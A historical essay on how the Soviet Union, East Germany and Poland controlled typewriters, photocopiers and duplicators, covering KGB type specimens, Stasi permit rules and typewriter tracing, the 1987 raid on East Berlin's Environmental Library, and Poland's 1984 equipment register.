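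Mikoyan's dates are imprecise. He says the typewriter rule came decades before the early 1960s. That would be before the KGB existed, so the first sheets must have gone to one of its predecessors. He also says the KGB's Fifth Directorate, its department for policing ideas, drew up rules for photocopiers in the early 1960s, but the KGB created that department only in 1967. Still, he spent much of his career in Soviet institutes and is more likely to have misremembered a date than to have invented the practice.

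His mention of stores could mean that the KGB's files covered private typewriters. He may have meant only the machines that shop staff used, but another detail in his memoir suggests that he also meant the machines for sale. The only typewriter he knew of that the KGB could not trace was one in his own home, which had never passed through a Soviet shop because his father had received it as a gift on an official visit to an East German typewriter factory. If the KGB had lacked specimens from home typewriters in general, his would not have been unusual.

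Documents that survive with old typewriters show that a type sample could easily have existed for each machine. The collector Shipilov (2026) owns a portable, described in *1956 Moskva 4 Serial # 6553*, that a Moscow factory finished on 17 March 1956 and the city's Central Department Store sold a week later. It still has its receipt and a factory control sheet with samples of its type. The factory could have typed a second sheet for the KGB, but the surviving sheet doesn't show that it did.

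These papers seldom named the buyer. Efremov (2025), in *1951 Moskva 2 Serial # 32771*, describes a typewriter whose control sheet names the buyer, E. E. Tomskih, and he calls this highly unusual. Shops could have kept separate lists of customers for the police, but neither Mikoyan nor the collectors with original papers describe any.

Without the buyer's name, a specimen was of limited use. If the KGB matched a leaflet to the factory sheet of a portable sold eight years earlier, it would learn the serial number and perhaps the shop, but it would still need a sales assistant who remembered the customer. Even the match was doubtful, because the factory typed the sheet before the machine had any wear.

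Office typewriters were much easier to trace because each had a fixed address and a known group of users, and the KGB could ask for a new type specimen at any time. Specimens therefore worked best on state-owned machines.

Soviet permit rules, which were separate from the rules on specimens, also seem not to have covered typewriters. Rosgvardia (2019), Russia's national guard, describes the permit system that the Soviet militia ran during the Second World War. The militia issued permits for weapons, explosives, fireworks, strong poisons, radioactive materials, printing works, duplicators, and seals and stamps. Typewriters are not on this list, so officials evidently did not group them with dangerous goods as they did duplicators.

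A wartime list doesn't rule out later licensing of typewriters by the government, and local police may have gone further than the rules required. But a duty to register is hard to keep secret, and American newspapers reported Romania's 1983 decree within about three weeks. A nationwide Soviet register of private owners should have left similar traces, such as a published order, a form or a penalty for failing to register. The KGB probably held typing specimens from most offices and from an unknown share of private machines, but had no complete list of who owned them.

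### The journal from the director's office

Mikoyan describes one investigation in which the KGB apparently used a specimen to identify a typewriter. Young people had produced a few dozen copies of an illegal journal that argued for "socialism with a human face", the slogan of the Czechoslovak reformers of 1968. The KGB traced the journal to a typewriter at the Institute of World Economy and International Relations in Moscow. The machine belonged to the secretary of the institute's director, and she had let her son-in-law use it. Five or six of the young people went to jail for a year, and the director fired the secretary.

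The specimen could have led the KGB only to the secretary, who had not typed the journal. Someone still had to connect the typewriter to her son-in-law, and him to his friends. This was comparatively easy in an office, because the secretary could not plausibly deny knowing who used her typewriter.

The story is probably second-hand. Mikoyan worked at this institute when he wrote his memoir in 2001, but in the Soviet period he edited a magazine at the Institute of Latin America. He doesn't say whether the KGB searched its whole file of specimens or began with a tip that the journal came from the institute. Starting from a tip would have been far less work, because the KGB would have needed the specimens only to work out which of the institute's typewriters to examine.

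The people who made the journal went to jail, while the woman responsible for the typewriter lost her job, which suggests that the crime lay in the text. Mikoyan does not name the charge, but prosecutors in the Russian republic normally used two articles of the criminal code against samizdat, and either allowed a one-year sentence. Article 70 carried six months to seven years in prison, possibly followed by internal exile, for "anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda". Article 190-1, added in 1966, carried up to three years for spreading deliberately false statements that defamed the Soviet system.

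Both articles applied to making a text as well as distributing it, and neither required the use of a particular machine, so a person who wrote out the same journal by hand committed the same offence. In Romania, by contrast, having an unregistered typewriter was an offence in itself.

KGB officers also confiscated equipment when they searched homes. OSA Archivum's record *АС 2805. Модель печатного устройства* (1976) concerns a model of a printing device that officers took from Vladimir Borisov on 13 September 1976. The record contains no mention of a criminal article. Officers could treat such a device as evidence of what its owner had printed or meant to print. Confiscation also stopped the owner from using it, even if he was never prosecuted.

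### Why photocopiers worried the KGB more

A photocopier removed most of the labour that had kept samizdat editions small. If a typist manages six pages an hour and a photocopier 20 pages a minute, making five copies of a 200-page typescript takes about 33 hours with carbon paper and 50 minutes with the photocopier. The fifth photocopy is as readable as the first. Photocopying also adds no typing errors, so readers could copy the copies without corrupting the text.

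Type specimens were little help against photocopying. A photocopy shows the typeface of the machine that typed the original, so matching it to a specimen could lead the police to the typist but not to a clerk who ran off 50 copies in another city. To catch or stop the clerk, the authorities had to control who used the photocopier.

The Soviet militia had licensed duplicators since at least the war, and the special procedures that Mikoyan describes put photocopiers under similar controls. He attributes these procedures to the KGB and the Communist Party's propaganda department. The Interior Ministry, which ran the militia, appears to have administered at least part of the system. The blog of Cobb Technologies, an American copier dealer, quotes the ministry's 1989 plan to "relinquish control over the acquisition, storage and operation of copying equipment". A dealer's blog is a weak source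 for Soviet policy, but the three stages in the quotation match what people who worked with the machines described.

### From licence to finished copy

The Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Print Shop Is Latest Beneficiary of Soviet Glasnost* reported in 1989 that possessing a photocopier had required a special government licence. Institutions had to obtain one, and a private person had little prospect of doing so. Time's *Playing Computer Catch-Up* noted that ordinary citizens were not allowed to own personal computers either.

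Institutions could acquire photocopiers much more easily. Mikoyan writes that the KGB could not prevent state organisations, including the institutes of the Academy of Sciences, from importing them. By about 1988, the British company Rank Xerox alone had 20,000 copiers in the Soviet Union, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor. The KGB evidently had to accept that photocopiers would spread, and it relied on the institutions to supervise them.

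The institution then kept the machine where staff could not casually reach it. At the newspaper Moscow News in 1987, young clerks operated six Xerox machines out of sight in a back office. The Christian Science Monitor's *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits* adds that the office was locked after hours. At the Institute of Latin America, the staff of a printing section did the copying.

Anyone who wanted a copy had to get a signature. At Moscow News, the head of the secretariat, the office that put the paper together, looked over the material before signing. Mikoyan needed written permission from his institute's director or a deputy to copy articles for his magazine. If anyone kept these signed papers, they formed a record of each approved job. Neither Mikoyan nor the Monitor mentions the logbooks that other accounts of communist offices describe, so practice may have varied.

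The authorities would blame whoever had signed. When the director of Mikoyan's institute heard about harmless illicit copying, he was enraged, because he expected to answer for all such cases. This gave directors a reason to be stricter than the KGB could have been by itself, since no KGB officer had time to read every article a research institute wanted to copy. A director who feared for his post would make sure that somebody read them.

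The KGB tested the institutions' controls by sending operatives to printing offices without a pass or permission to try to use the machines. When they succeeded, as they often did, their superiors visited the office and reproached the staff for their lack of vigilance, a mild penalty compared with what the illegal journal's writers received.

### How people got round the rules

The staff who ran the machines were the weak point in these controls. At Moscow News, the Monitor's reporter skipped the official procedure several times by smiling at the clerks, and employees were known to get into the locked office after hours to make personal copies. The newspaper guarded its personnel office more carefully. Whenever the head of personnel went on holiday, it secured her door with a padlock, string and sealing wax, so that any entry would break the seal.

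At the Institute of Latin America, outsiders or colleagues bribed the printing section to copy philosophical works by the early twentieth-century writer Nikolai Berdyaev and poems by the singer Vladimir Vysotsky. After the director ordered his staff to stop, the copying continued and the bribes got larger. According to Mikoyan, the strict order raised the price because operators wanted more money for the greater risk, and some customers were willing to pay it.

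Mikoyan reports no case in which his institute's printing section copied a politically dangerous text. He could only know about copying that somebody noticed, and people with the most dangerous texts would have been the most careful to hide it. But operators who took bribes to copy other texts could plausibly have refused these, because the same bribe would not have made up for the greater risk. An operator caught with Vysotsky's poems could expect a reprimand, while one caught with an attack on the leadership might face prison.

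The rules therefore let through a good deal of harmless material, at a price, but probably kept most openly political texts off office machines. Mikoyan describes the general standard as "not allowed but possible". He thinks only the KGB and the party's Central Committee offices may have enforced strict discipline. His own case shows that personal standing mattered, since after a while his institute let him sign his own permissions.

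### What the controls cost

Mikoyan says the need for formal permission hindered research fellows and many others in the Soviet bureaucracy. Neither he nor anyone else in these accounts quantifies the burden of the copier rules. The few numbers available measure the scarcity of copying and printing in general, which had several causes.

Rank Xerox's 20,000 machines served a country of about 280 million people, or one for every 14,000. Counting other manufacturers' copiers would lower the number of people per machine, but most people in a large institute would still have shared a few machines, and most people elsewhere would have had no lawful access to a copier.

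Printing was also slow. Jeffrey Barrie, who helped set up the new print shop in Moscow in 1989, told the Los Angeles Times that a rush job in the city took about four weeks. He promised to do it in two days, without an order "signed and countersigned by a dozen different officials". Barrie was advertising his business, so he had reason to exaggerate the delays and paperwork elsewhere. But Western companies and embassies were paying to have their stationery, manuals and newsletters printed abroad and flown to Moscow, and his shop could charge double the usual American prices. Customers would hardly have accepted either expense if local printers had been quick.

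The paperwork itself probably took little labor. If each of the 20,000 Xerox machines handled 20 jobs a day and each signature took ten minutes (both figures are invented), the signatures would have taken about 67,000 hours a day. That is the work of some 8,300 full-time employees, a tiny fraction of the Soviet workforce.

The larger loss was the copying and sharing that researchers never attempted, which does not appear in the permission records. A researcher who needed a director's signature to copy a ten-page article might take notes instead, or might never show the article to a colleague in another city. Scientists elsewhere routinely sent each other copies of papers before publication, so specialists could learn of a result months before it appeared in a journal. Soviet scientists could do the same only if someone approved the copying or knowingly ignored it.

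Removing the copier rules alone would not have fixed this. In *Information Transfer in Soviet Science and Engineering*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Parrott (1981) traced the weaknesses of the Soviet information system to insular institutions, poor coordination between related activities and deep suspicion of the outside world. An institute unwilling to share its findings would have withheld them however many photocopiers it had. Money was also short. The new Moscow print shop planned to do three-quarters of its business in foreign currency, partly because it had to import its paper and ink.

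### How the copier rules ended

The controls loosened in stages under Mikhail Gorbachev, and the early steps often kept a state organisation in charge. Tech Monitor reported that Rank Xerox and a Soviet state publishing body planned to open copy shops in Moscow by the end of 1988, where foreigners would pay in convertible currency and Soviet citizens in roubles. The shops would have let people get documents copied without working for an institution that owned a machine. Staff would still have operated the copiers, and could presumably have refused to copy a document.

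Cooperatives, the small private businesses that Gorbachev had legalised, were harder for the state to supervise. On 29 December 1988 the USSR Council of Ministers issued two lists of restricted activities in *Proscribed Areas of Cooperative Activity* (1988). The first list banned cooperatives altogether from publishing works of science, literature or art. It also banned them from making weapons, explosives or official stamps, all of which the militia had licensed during the war.

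The manufacture of duplicating and copying equipment was on the second, less severe list. A cooperative could make photocopiers, but only under a contract with an organisation that already made them as its main work, so the rule was not the ban it is sometimes called. In practice, a cooperative could supply a state manufacturer but not compete with it independently, and the manufacturer could end the business by refusing or cancelling the contract. The same list covered perfume, discotheques and children's camps, so by this time officials no longer treated making copiers as quite so dangerous as making bombs.

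The print shop that Barrie promoted opened on Gorky Street in central Moscow in March 1989. It was a joint venture between a Toronto company and the Soviet publishing house Kniga, which held 51 per cent. Barrie said that customers would need neither the party's permission nor a censor's stamp. But he expected the customers to be mainly Western companies and embassies at first. He told the Los Angeles Times that if he opened the shop to everyone, 30 people would be queuing outside to use the computers.

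On 19 October 1989 four senior officials, including KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov, sent a proposal on information policy to the Politburo, the party's highest committee. The Politburo approved it on 18 November. The Wilson Center's *On Additional Measures in the Informational Sphere* (1989) gives the text in English. Institutions, cooperatives and citizens would be able to use copying equipment for any material whose contents did not break the constitution or the law. Libraries and cultural organisations could accept copiers as gifts, including from foreign donors.

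Under the old rules, an official had to approve a text before anyone could copy it. The proposal would let people copy without prior approval, though the state could prosecute them afterwards if the text was illegal. The proposal did not settle how much this would protect people, because that depended on which texts the law still prohibited.

The four officials justified the change on political and diplomatic grounds and did not mention the time that Soviet researchers lost. They wrote of democratisation and removing obsolete restrictions, and reported that Western delegates at a recent conference in London had promised to raise these issues again, including at a human rights meeting due in Moscow in 1991.

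The Politburo sent the proposal to the Council of Ministers to be put into practice, so its decision did not change the rules by itself. The Interior Ministry drew up its own plan to give up control of copying equipment in the same year. The press law of June 1990 then abolished censorship, which removed the main reason for checking what people copied.

Habits changed more slowly than the rules. Another record at OSA Archivum summarises an undated article by the editor of *Ekspress-Khronika*, an independent newspaper of the Gorbachev years. A company had signed a contract to copy the paper but then failed to do so, because it feared a conflict with the Soviet authorities. The company's managers had learned to treat copying as dangerous, so the authorities did not have to refuse a permit or seize a machine to stop the job.

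In August 1991, hard-liners in the party, the army and the KGB tried to take power and banned broadcasts by reformist radio and television. One of their leaders was Kryuchkov, who had signed the proposal to free the copiers less than two years earlier. The government newspaper *Izvestia* refused to print an appeal by Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, and workers at a state printing plant went on strike over the refusal. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that some independent publications still kept going with photocopiers, fax machines and computers, and put up posters in Moscow's underground stations.

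## East German duplication permits and the Stasi's typewriter identification

East Germany required a permit for each text that people printed or duplicated, whatever machine they used. A separate ordinance made printing and copying firms register with the police. Unlike Romania's rules, neither of these required private owners to declare their typewriters.

In a dissertation written at the Stasi's law school, three Stasi officers recommended using both rules against unwanted printed matter (Lubas, Eschberger and Ludwig, 1983). They wanted to suppress open letters, invitations to unapproved gatherings, blank forms for collecting signatures, mail art, texts with literary pretensions, and quotations from the classics of Marxism-Leninism taken out of context. They added badges, stickers and sew-on patches because they were concerned about what they called the subversive misuse of young people.

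### The register of printing firms

The older rule, an ordinance of 22 December 1950, applied to commercial printers and duplicating businesses. Owners had to register the firm with the county office of the People's Police, the ordinary police, send it an inventory and keep it current, and let officers into their workrooms to check the printing and copying. These duties appear in the ordinance's penalty clause, as reworded by the government in 1968 in the *Anpassungsverordnung* (1979), an adaptation ordinance later reprinted with the criminal code. The clause doesn't specify what the inventory listed, but it presumably covered presses and duplicators.

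An owner who broke these rules faced a reprimand or a fine of 10 to 300 marks, and the police could confiscate the objects involved. The head of the local police office decided such cases. *Geltendes Recht* (1988), an index of East German law then in force, still lists the ordinance, so it lasted almost as long as the state.

The government issued two similar measures on the same day, both published in the official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1950). One required commercial photographers to register with the police. Under the other, people could go to prison for keeping racing pigeons without permission, or for releasing them without permission to carry messages or take photographs. The pigeon measure replaced a 1938 German law on carrier pigeons, so this kind of control predated the communist government.

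A register of firms could help the police find a printer who took on an illegal job after hours, but it was little use for finding a duplicator in someone's cellar, because a private group was not a business and had no reason to be listed.

### A permit for every text

The second rule closed this gap. Lubas and colleagues date it to 20 July 1965, but the gazette page they cite is from 1959. The Gesetzblatt der DDR's *Anordnung über das Genehmigungsverfahren für die Herstellung von Druck- und Vervielfältigungserzeugnissen* (1959) required a state permit to make printed or duplicated matter, regardless of the number of copies or the kind of machine, device or object used. Even certain rubber stamps counted. Read literally, the order covered five carbon copies of a poem, although its definition does not mention typewriters.

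The Ministry of Culture handled texts from central state bodies, and district and county councils handled the rest. The county councils handled items such as letterheads, tickets, posters, labels and family announcements.

A choir that wanted to print a song for its own singers had to apply in writing to the county council's department of internal affairs. It enclosed two copies of the full text, with a German version if the words were foreign. Under the conditions in the Gesetzblatt der DDR, the department could approve the song if it complied with the law, the "principles of socialist construction" and the needs of cultural policy, and if the economic plan had enough material to spare. The printer could start work only once the permit arrived.

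Each copy normally had to carry the permit number and the printer's registration number. After the run, the printer certified the number of copies under the permit stamp, and the choir made sure the council got a copy. The printer or the choir kept the stamped manuscript for at least two years. The choir needed the council's consent to change a verse, and a new permit if it ran out of copies.

With these numbers, the police could trace an approved text to its printer and applicant without examining the type. People who made forbidden texts left the numbers off, but this made the sheets suspect. If they invented a number, an officer could check it against the council's files. The state exempted some texts from the imprint, so a missing number did not by itself prove an offence.

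The *Anpassungsverordnung* also reworded the penalties for this order. The 1968 version set a reprimand or a fine of 10 to 300 marks for anyone who deliberately or negligently made, commissioned or issued a text without a permit, left off the imprint, or obstructed an inspection. The fine could rise to 1,000 marks if someone acted deliberately for gain or from similarly antisocial motives, repeated a deliberate offence within two years, or caused or risked greater damage.

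Officials could also confiscate the unapproved texts and the equipment used to make them, without compensation and even if the equipment belonged to somebody else. For a small group, losing a duplicator was probably worse than paying 300 marks. The rule also discouraged lending, since a parish or office could lose its duplicator over a leaflet it had never seen.

East German officials decided which texts people could copy, whereas the Romanian militia decided who could have a typewriter. The East German officials could also confiscate the machine if someone copied without asking. This system didn't require a file on every owner, but officials had to read a large number of harmless texts. In a hypothetical county council that received 30 applications a day and spent 15 minutes on each, reading them would have occupied one official full-time.

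### Why the Stasi liked small fines

The Stasi had much harsher laws available. But according to the commentary in the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi files, using them openly against people who had merely expressed an opinion would have damaged East Germany's reputation abroad and lacked secure legal backing. The collection includes a paper in which the Stasi considered how to treat such activities as administrative offences.

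The 1959 order also let the state punish someone for duplicating a text without a permit, whether or not the text was hostile. If a student copied a page of Lenin that embarrassed the government, an official only had to show that the student had no permit and did not have to argue that Lenin was hostile to socialism.

The procedure was also quiet. The head of the office that issued permits imposed the fines, so the Stasi did not have to appear. Lubas and colleagues describe how the offender received a written decision, in person or by post, with reasons and a notice of the right to appeal. There was no public trial for Western reporters to attend. The Stasi could still influence the outcome by having its investigators persuade the official in charge, as the dissertation envisages. The official could enlist parents, the youth welfare service and colleagues from work to put pressure on young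 offenders.

The Stasi was interested in police powers as well as the fine. The People's Police Act allowed officers to search people and homes, seize property, make arrests and break up meetings. According to the Stasi-Mediathek's commentary, the Stasi particularly wanted to act against printed matter and get into the church rooms that opposition groups used. Under the rules described in the paper, officials could open proceedings up to a year after an offence if a prosecutor asked them to.

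Stasi authors Kaersten, Maehlitz and colleagues (1988) later acknowledged that other state bodies were normally responsible for such offences, but argued that the class struggle required the Stasi to act itself. They added that politically significant offences usually endangered public order too, so officers could use their powers under the police act.

Erich Mielke, the minister for state security, had made a similar case for simple proceedings at a conference in 1979. Mielke (1979) thought them especially useful against unapproved publication in the West. He valued them because they were fast and let the authorities question people, carry out searches and seizures, and obtain evidence they could use officially.

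These papers show what the Stasi wanted, but not how often officials imposed the fines. Lubas and colleagues list deliberate copying without a permit among objectionable ways of making a petition, alongside claiming that government policy breached the constitution. An official could therefore use this minor offence to make a petitioner look more hostile.

The Stasi also continued to open criminal investigations over home-made publications. In the mid-1980s, Gilbert Radulovic put together a brochure about punk, *Erinnerung an eine Jugendbewegung: Punk* ("Memory of a Youth Movement: Punk"), for friends in East Germany and abroad. The Stasi put him under surveillance under the code name "Schreiber" ("Writer"), had him brought in for questioning and opened a criminal investigation. The brochure did not call for revolt, though its foreign readers may have made his case more serious. The Bundesarchiv,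 Germany's federal archive, has published documents from the case.

### Finding the typewriter behind an anonymous text

Before officials could fine anyone for an unsigned leaflet, the Stasi had to find its author. The typewriter used to write it was one possible lead.

In 1984 the Stasi's Leipzig office had a picture catalogue for tracing typewriters. The Bundesarchiv's record, *Schreibmaschinen-Bilderkatalog als Hilfsmittel für die Fahndung nach Schreibmaschinen* (1984), lists it among the papers of the department that watched churches, culture and the underground. The title doesn't make clear whether the pictures showed typefaces or whole machines. An officer could have used pictures of typefaces to work out the likely make from a leaflet without waiting for a laboratory. If the catalogue showed whole machines, an informer could have used it to identify the model of a typewriter seen in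 a friend's flat.

The Stasi could not use either sort of picture to tell apart two machines of the same model. For that it needed type specimens, which it could get without asking owners to visit a police station. Its postal control department opened letters and kept copies. A typed letter with the sender's name, a date and often an address would have made a good specimen, and the sender need never have known. Applications for print permits could also have supplied specimens, because applicants had to submit the full manuscript and many would have typed it. There is no direct evidence that the Stasi built its typewriter files from either source.

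Typing specimens from daily life had an advantage over the ones Romanian owners typed at the police station. Each new letter showed the machine's current state, so the file could stay up to date without yearly inspections. But the file could cover only typewriters that people used for everyday writing. Someone who bought a second typewriter and used it only for leaflets, as Ion Bugan did in Romania, would have left no ordinary letters to compare them with.

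Once investigators had a suspect, they could take a sample directly. Zank, Knoblauch and colleagues (1981), in another Stasi dissertation, discuss how to do this with handwriting. The sample had to be comparable with the anonymous text, and investigators could not force a suspect to write one, so they had to find a suitable way to persuade him. Typewriter samples did not require the suspect's cooperation, because an officer who had seized the machine could type the same words as the leaflet himself.

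When investigators had no suspect, they had to search the files, which was practical only if clerks had sorted them. The postal control department developed rules for sorting handwriting. A record titled *Kopien von Briefen aus der Postkontrolle und Klassifizierungsalgorithmen zur lateinischen Schreibschrift* lists copies of intercepted letters together with "classification algorithms", or set steps for assigning a sample to a class. Typewriting can be sorted in the same way.

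Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that clerks record five features of each sample and each feature has four possible values. This gives 4⁵, or 1,024, classes. If a file of 100,000 samples were spread evenly among them, each class would have about 98, which one examiner could compare with a leaflet in an afternoon. If the samples were spread unevenly, some classes could be much larger and take longer to check.

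But the clerks must code both the leaflet and the matching sample correctly. If they get each feature right 95 per cent of the time, all ten entries are right in only 60 per cent of cases (0.95¹⁰). In the other 40 per cent, the examiner looks in the wrong class and doesn't find the match. Also checking the 15 classes that differ from the leaflet's in one feature raises the chance of reaching the right sample to about 91 per cent, but leaves roughly 1,560 samples to compare.

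The archive record of the Leipzig catalogue doesn't include how many typewriters it covered, how many type specimens the Stasi held or how many authors the Stasi identified through them. The catalogue shows that officers in one district still considered typewriters worth tracing in 1984, but not that they succeeded, since a police force may keep a tool for years because of a few good results.

### The church exemption

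The 1959 order let some organisations duplicate internal material, such as circulars and instructions, on their own machines without a permit. It listed state bodies, state-owned firms, the officially approved parties and the mass organisations (such as the trade unions and youth league), but did not list churches.

The churches nevertheless held a state print permit that entitled them to issue publications "for internal church use" without submitting each one to a censor, according to the Stasi-Mediathek page *Weitere „operative Aufklärungs-, Kontroll- und vorbeugende Maßnahmen“ zur Aktion „Falle“* (1987). The legal basis may have been a clause in the 1959 order that let officials grant general print permits as well as permits for single texts. The government could also have provided for the churches when it amended the order in 1975.

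East German churches could duplicate texts for internal use without prior approval, and opposition groups that met in church rooms used this permission for their own periodicals. A magazine about polluted rivers could go out marked "for internal church use" if a parish would shelter it. The state had apparently meant to exempt parish newsletters, but the permission depended on who would use a text, and officials could not easily check who read a magazine after it left the building.

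The Stasi had noticed the problem by 1983, when Lubas and colleagues listed material intended only for internal church use among the things to suppress. It could not cancel the permission without a public quarrel with the churches. The internal-use label also gave readers and editors some protection, because officials had to argue that a magazine fell outside the permission before they could call it illegal.

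### The raid on the Environmental Library

The best-known user of this shelter was the Environmental Library (Umweltbibliothek), which opened on 2 September 1986 in an East Berlin basement provided by Pastor Hans Simon of the Zion Church. Its founders, including Wolfgang Rüddenklau, Carlo Jordan and Christian Halbrock, modelled it on Poland's "Flying University", which organised uncensored lectures. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Umweltblätter [Environmental Pamphlets]* (1987), the library soon began to publish its own magazine, later called *Umweltblätter*. Visitors could also read Western books there and learn about pollution that the government kept secret.

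The Stasi was after a different title, the banned opposition paper *Grenzfall* ("Border Case"). It planned an operation code-named "Falle" ("Trap") to surprise activists while they were printing the paper in the library. Catching them at the machine would have given the police the text, the duplicator and the operators together, which type specimens could not do.

Officers and a public prosecutor entered the basement on the night of 24–25 November 1987 and found no sign of *Grenzfall*. According to Orte der Einheit, a website on places connected with German unification, the officers still arrested seven people, one of them 14 years old. The seven included Rüddenklau and Bert Schlegel. German History in Documents and Images' *Umwelt-Bibliothek [Environmental Library]* (1987) reports that the officers confiscated all the library's printing machines and its copies of *Umweltblätter*.

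Mielke wrote to the heads of Stasi departments about the arrests and falsely claimed that the group had been duplicating *Grenzfall*. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, he also used the letter to order the department heads to stop any protests and keep "known hostile persons" from travelling to East Berlin.

Protests began anyway. The activists told Western reporters about the raid, and supporters held vigils at the church. Tom Sello, who took part, later recalled about 20 to 30 people outside, according to the Duitsland Instituut, a Dutch centre for German studies. Western stations then broadcast the news into East Germany. The Stasi report *Reaktionen der Bevölkerung auf die staatlichen Maßnahmen* (1987) collected people's comments about the search of church rooms.

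The government gave way under domestic and foreign pressure. Mielke told his departments that the arrest warrants against Rüddenklau and Schlegel had been lifted. But the criminal investigations of both men continued, and in the same notice he ordered closer checks on people who had already attracted attention around the church. On 1 December Mielke's deputy, Rudi Mittig, ordered more inquiries into the library's circle. On 10 December Mielke issued further instructions on the opposition, which the Stasi-Mediathek has published as *Minister Mielke zum weiteren Vorgehen nach der Stasi-Razzia in der Zionskirche* (1987).

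The raid produced the publicity that the Stasi had hoped to avoid by planning small fines. Western television could report on a prosecutor, arrest warrants and a 14-year-old in custody. A written penalty from the council might have attracted less attention, and the 1959 order allowed officials to confiscate a duplicator without jailing anybody. They would still have needed to show that the group had printed something the church's permission didn't cover, and the Stasi had failed to find the one paper that would have made this easy. Taking machines out of a church could have caused a protest in any case.

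At a meeting in the Zion Church 25 years later, the speakers agreed that the raid had been the beginning of the end of East Germany. They had reason to give it a large role, since they were marking the opposition's own history. The raid's effect on the library is more certain. In November 1987 the library was a basement reading room known mainly to activists and the Stasi, and by December it was known in both German states.

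## Poland's register of printing equipment and the underground press

The Polish government registered duplicators, photocopiers and even hand-operated screen-printing frames, yet Poland had the largest underground press in the Soviet bloc. Poles called this press the "second circulation"; the first was what the censors had passed. Polish History's *A Community in print* dates the second circulation from 1976 to 1989. When the poet Czesław Miłosz came to Warsaw in 1981, soon after winning the Nobel Prize, he visited a private flat to meet the people who had been printing his poems, which the state had banned in 1951.

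### The regulation of August 1984

The Council of Ministers set out the rules in a regulation of 20 August 1984, published in the official journal of laws, Dziennik Ustaw (1984). The regulation replaced a 1949 measure on licensing printing firms, a 1965 resolution on small-scale printing services and 1983 rules for craft printers. Its annex lists 14 kinds of equipment, which fall into two groups.

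| Group | Equipment |
|---|---|
| Printing-trade machines (items 1–8) | Typesetting machines; matrices for making type; reproduction cameras; machines for copying and etching printing plates; presses for making plates; printing presses of every size and technique; proof presses; machines for labels, small jobs and packaging |
| Office and small machines (items 9–14) | Stencil duplicators; spirit duplicators; xerographic copiers; other copiers, including thermal ones; light-sensitive copiers; hand screen-printing devices |

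Typewriters are not on the list. The first item, machines for setting "single characters and texts", describes typesetting equipment, and a government that wanted to register something as common as a typewriter would surely have named it. The regulation did cover rubber stamps, whose makers had to keep an impression of each stamp and the name of the person who collected it. This gave the state specimens of stamps, but it did not ask for typewriter specimens.

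Anyone who printed for distribution or as a service needed a permit from the minister of culture and art. Applicants gave the serial number, maker and format of each machine, a plan of where it would stand, and proof of where they had obtained it. They also had to explain why the printing works was needed and have a ministry, provincial authority or similar body confirm the explanation.

The minister could refuse if the premises were unsafe, if the applicant had lost a permit in the past three years or could not show a source of materials, or if the planned work would break the press law or any other law. These grounds concerned the business, whereas Romanian officers could refuse an owner they considered dangerous. But the requirement of a confirmed need gave Polish officials wide discretion to refuse applicants.

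State bodies, cooperatives, trade unions, churches and other organisations did not need this permit if they printed only for their own use on machines from the second group. Instead, they had to register the machines within 14 days of getting them. Private individuals who had such a machine also had to register it. Ministries, other central bodies and two large cooperative organisations registered their own equipment and that of the institutions under them. The provincial administrations registered everything else.

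Each registration document named a person responsible for the work and for keeping the machine secure. It also entitled the holder to buy printing materials, so anyone without one would have had trouble buying stencils or ink legally.

Printers kept an order book that recorded the customer's name and address, the title, the print run and the date of the censor's consent. They had to keep the book for ten years and the approved text for two. The controls resembled those on Soviet copier rooms, but the Polish government published them.

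The regulation contains no fine or prison term. Officials could withdraw a permit after a written warning, or cancel a registration if somebody had used the machine for illegal printing. These were serious threats to a licensed firm, but an underground printer had no permit, so the state had to punish him under other laws.

### Registering the same machines again

Holders of office and small machines that were already registered had about four months, until the end of 1984, to register them again. The regulation doesn't include an explanation. One likely reason is that the government had changed who kept the records. Under the previous rules, printed in Dziennik Ustaw (1983), craftsmen had to register their machines with the district censorship office and could print only commercial and advertising matter. The minister of culture had signed those rules on 20 July 1983, the same day that the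 Council of State, Poland's collective head of state, voted to end martial law. A second round of registration would also have shown officials which machines had disappeared since the first.

The censors soon arranged to get the records back in a crisis. Monitor Polski's *Zarządzenie Prezesa Głównego Urzędu Kontroli Publikacji i Widowisk* (1985) is an order that the head of the censorship office signed on 18 February 1985. It required provincial governors to hand their registers to the censors immediately if the state declared an emergency over internal security. Everyone with listed equipment would then need an additional permit, and would have to stop using the machines and lock them up until they had it.

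The government never declared such an emergency, so nobody tested the plan. It would have worked quickly on offices and licensed printers, because the censors would have had their names and addresses on the first day, but it would have done nothing about duplicators missing from the register.

### From typed bulletins to printed books

Polish censors had controlled printing works since 1948, almost thirty years before the underground press, known as the second circulation, began. It grew out of the workers' protests of June 1976 and the Workers' Defence Committee, which intellectuals formed to help the workers the state had punished. The committee's members printed their names, addresses and telephone numbers in their bulletin. Niemcy dla Solidarności's *Second Circuit* recounts that most underground magazines soon named their editors too, which brought them more helpers and readers.

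Output jumped after the strikes of August 1980, which led to the founding of Solidarity, an independent trade union that grew to about ten million members. According to the Polish parliament's library (Sejm Library, 2019), people launched about 400 journals without permits within a few months. Independent publishing houses brought out about 2,000 titles before martial law ended this period in December 1981.

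An act of July 1981 briefly exempted several kinds of text from advance censorship, according to *Prawne podstawy cenzury prasy w okresie stanu wojennego w Polsce*, a study of press censorship under martial law (Bagieńska-Masiota, 2014). Trade unions could print bulletins for their own members if they marked them for internal distribution, much as East German churches did. The act also exempted some texts printed in no more than 100 copies.

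Printers could produce far more copies of a book than typists could. In 1977 printers secretly made 3,000 copies of a novel by Tadeusz Konwicki, according to Polish History. If the book had 200 pages, typists making five carbon copies at a time at six pages an hour would have needed about 20,000 hours, or ten people working full-time for a year. But the novel was printed at a state printing house, so its print run is a poor guide to what a group with a duplicator in a basement could produce.

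### How the underground printed

In *Techniki druku w podziemiu w okresie stanu wojennego*, Polak and Galij-Skarbińska name the stencil duplicator, screen printing and offset printing as the three most important techniques of underground printing under martial law.

To make a stencil, a typist took the ribbon out of the typewriter and typed on a coated sheet, so that the keys cut the letters through the coating. A printer then wrapped the sheet around the drum of a stencil duplicator, and ink passed through the cuts onto the paper. The Polish name for this machine means "protein duplicator", after the coating on the stencil. Culture.pl's *Drugi Obieg* reports that people copied texts "using egg whites and grain alcohol", which is probably a garbled reference to the protein duplicator and the spirit duplicator.

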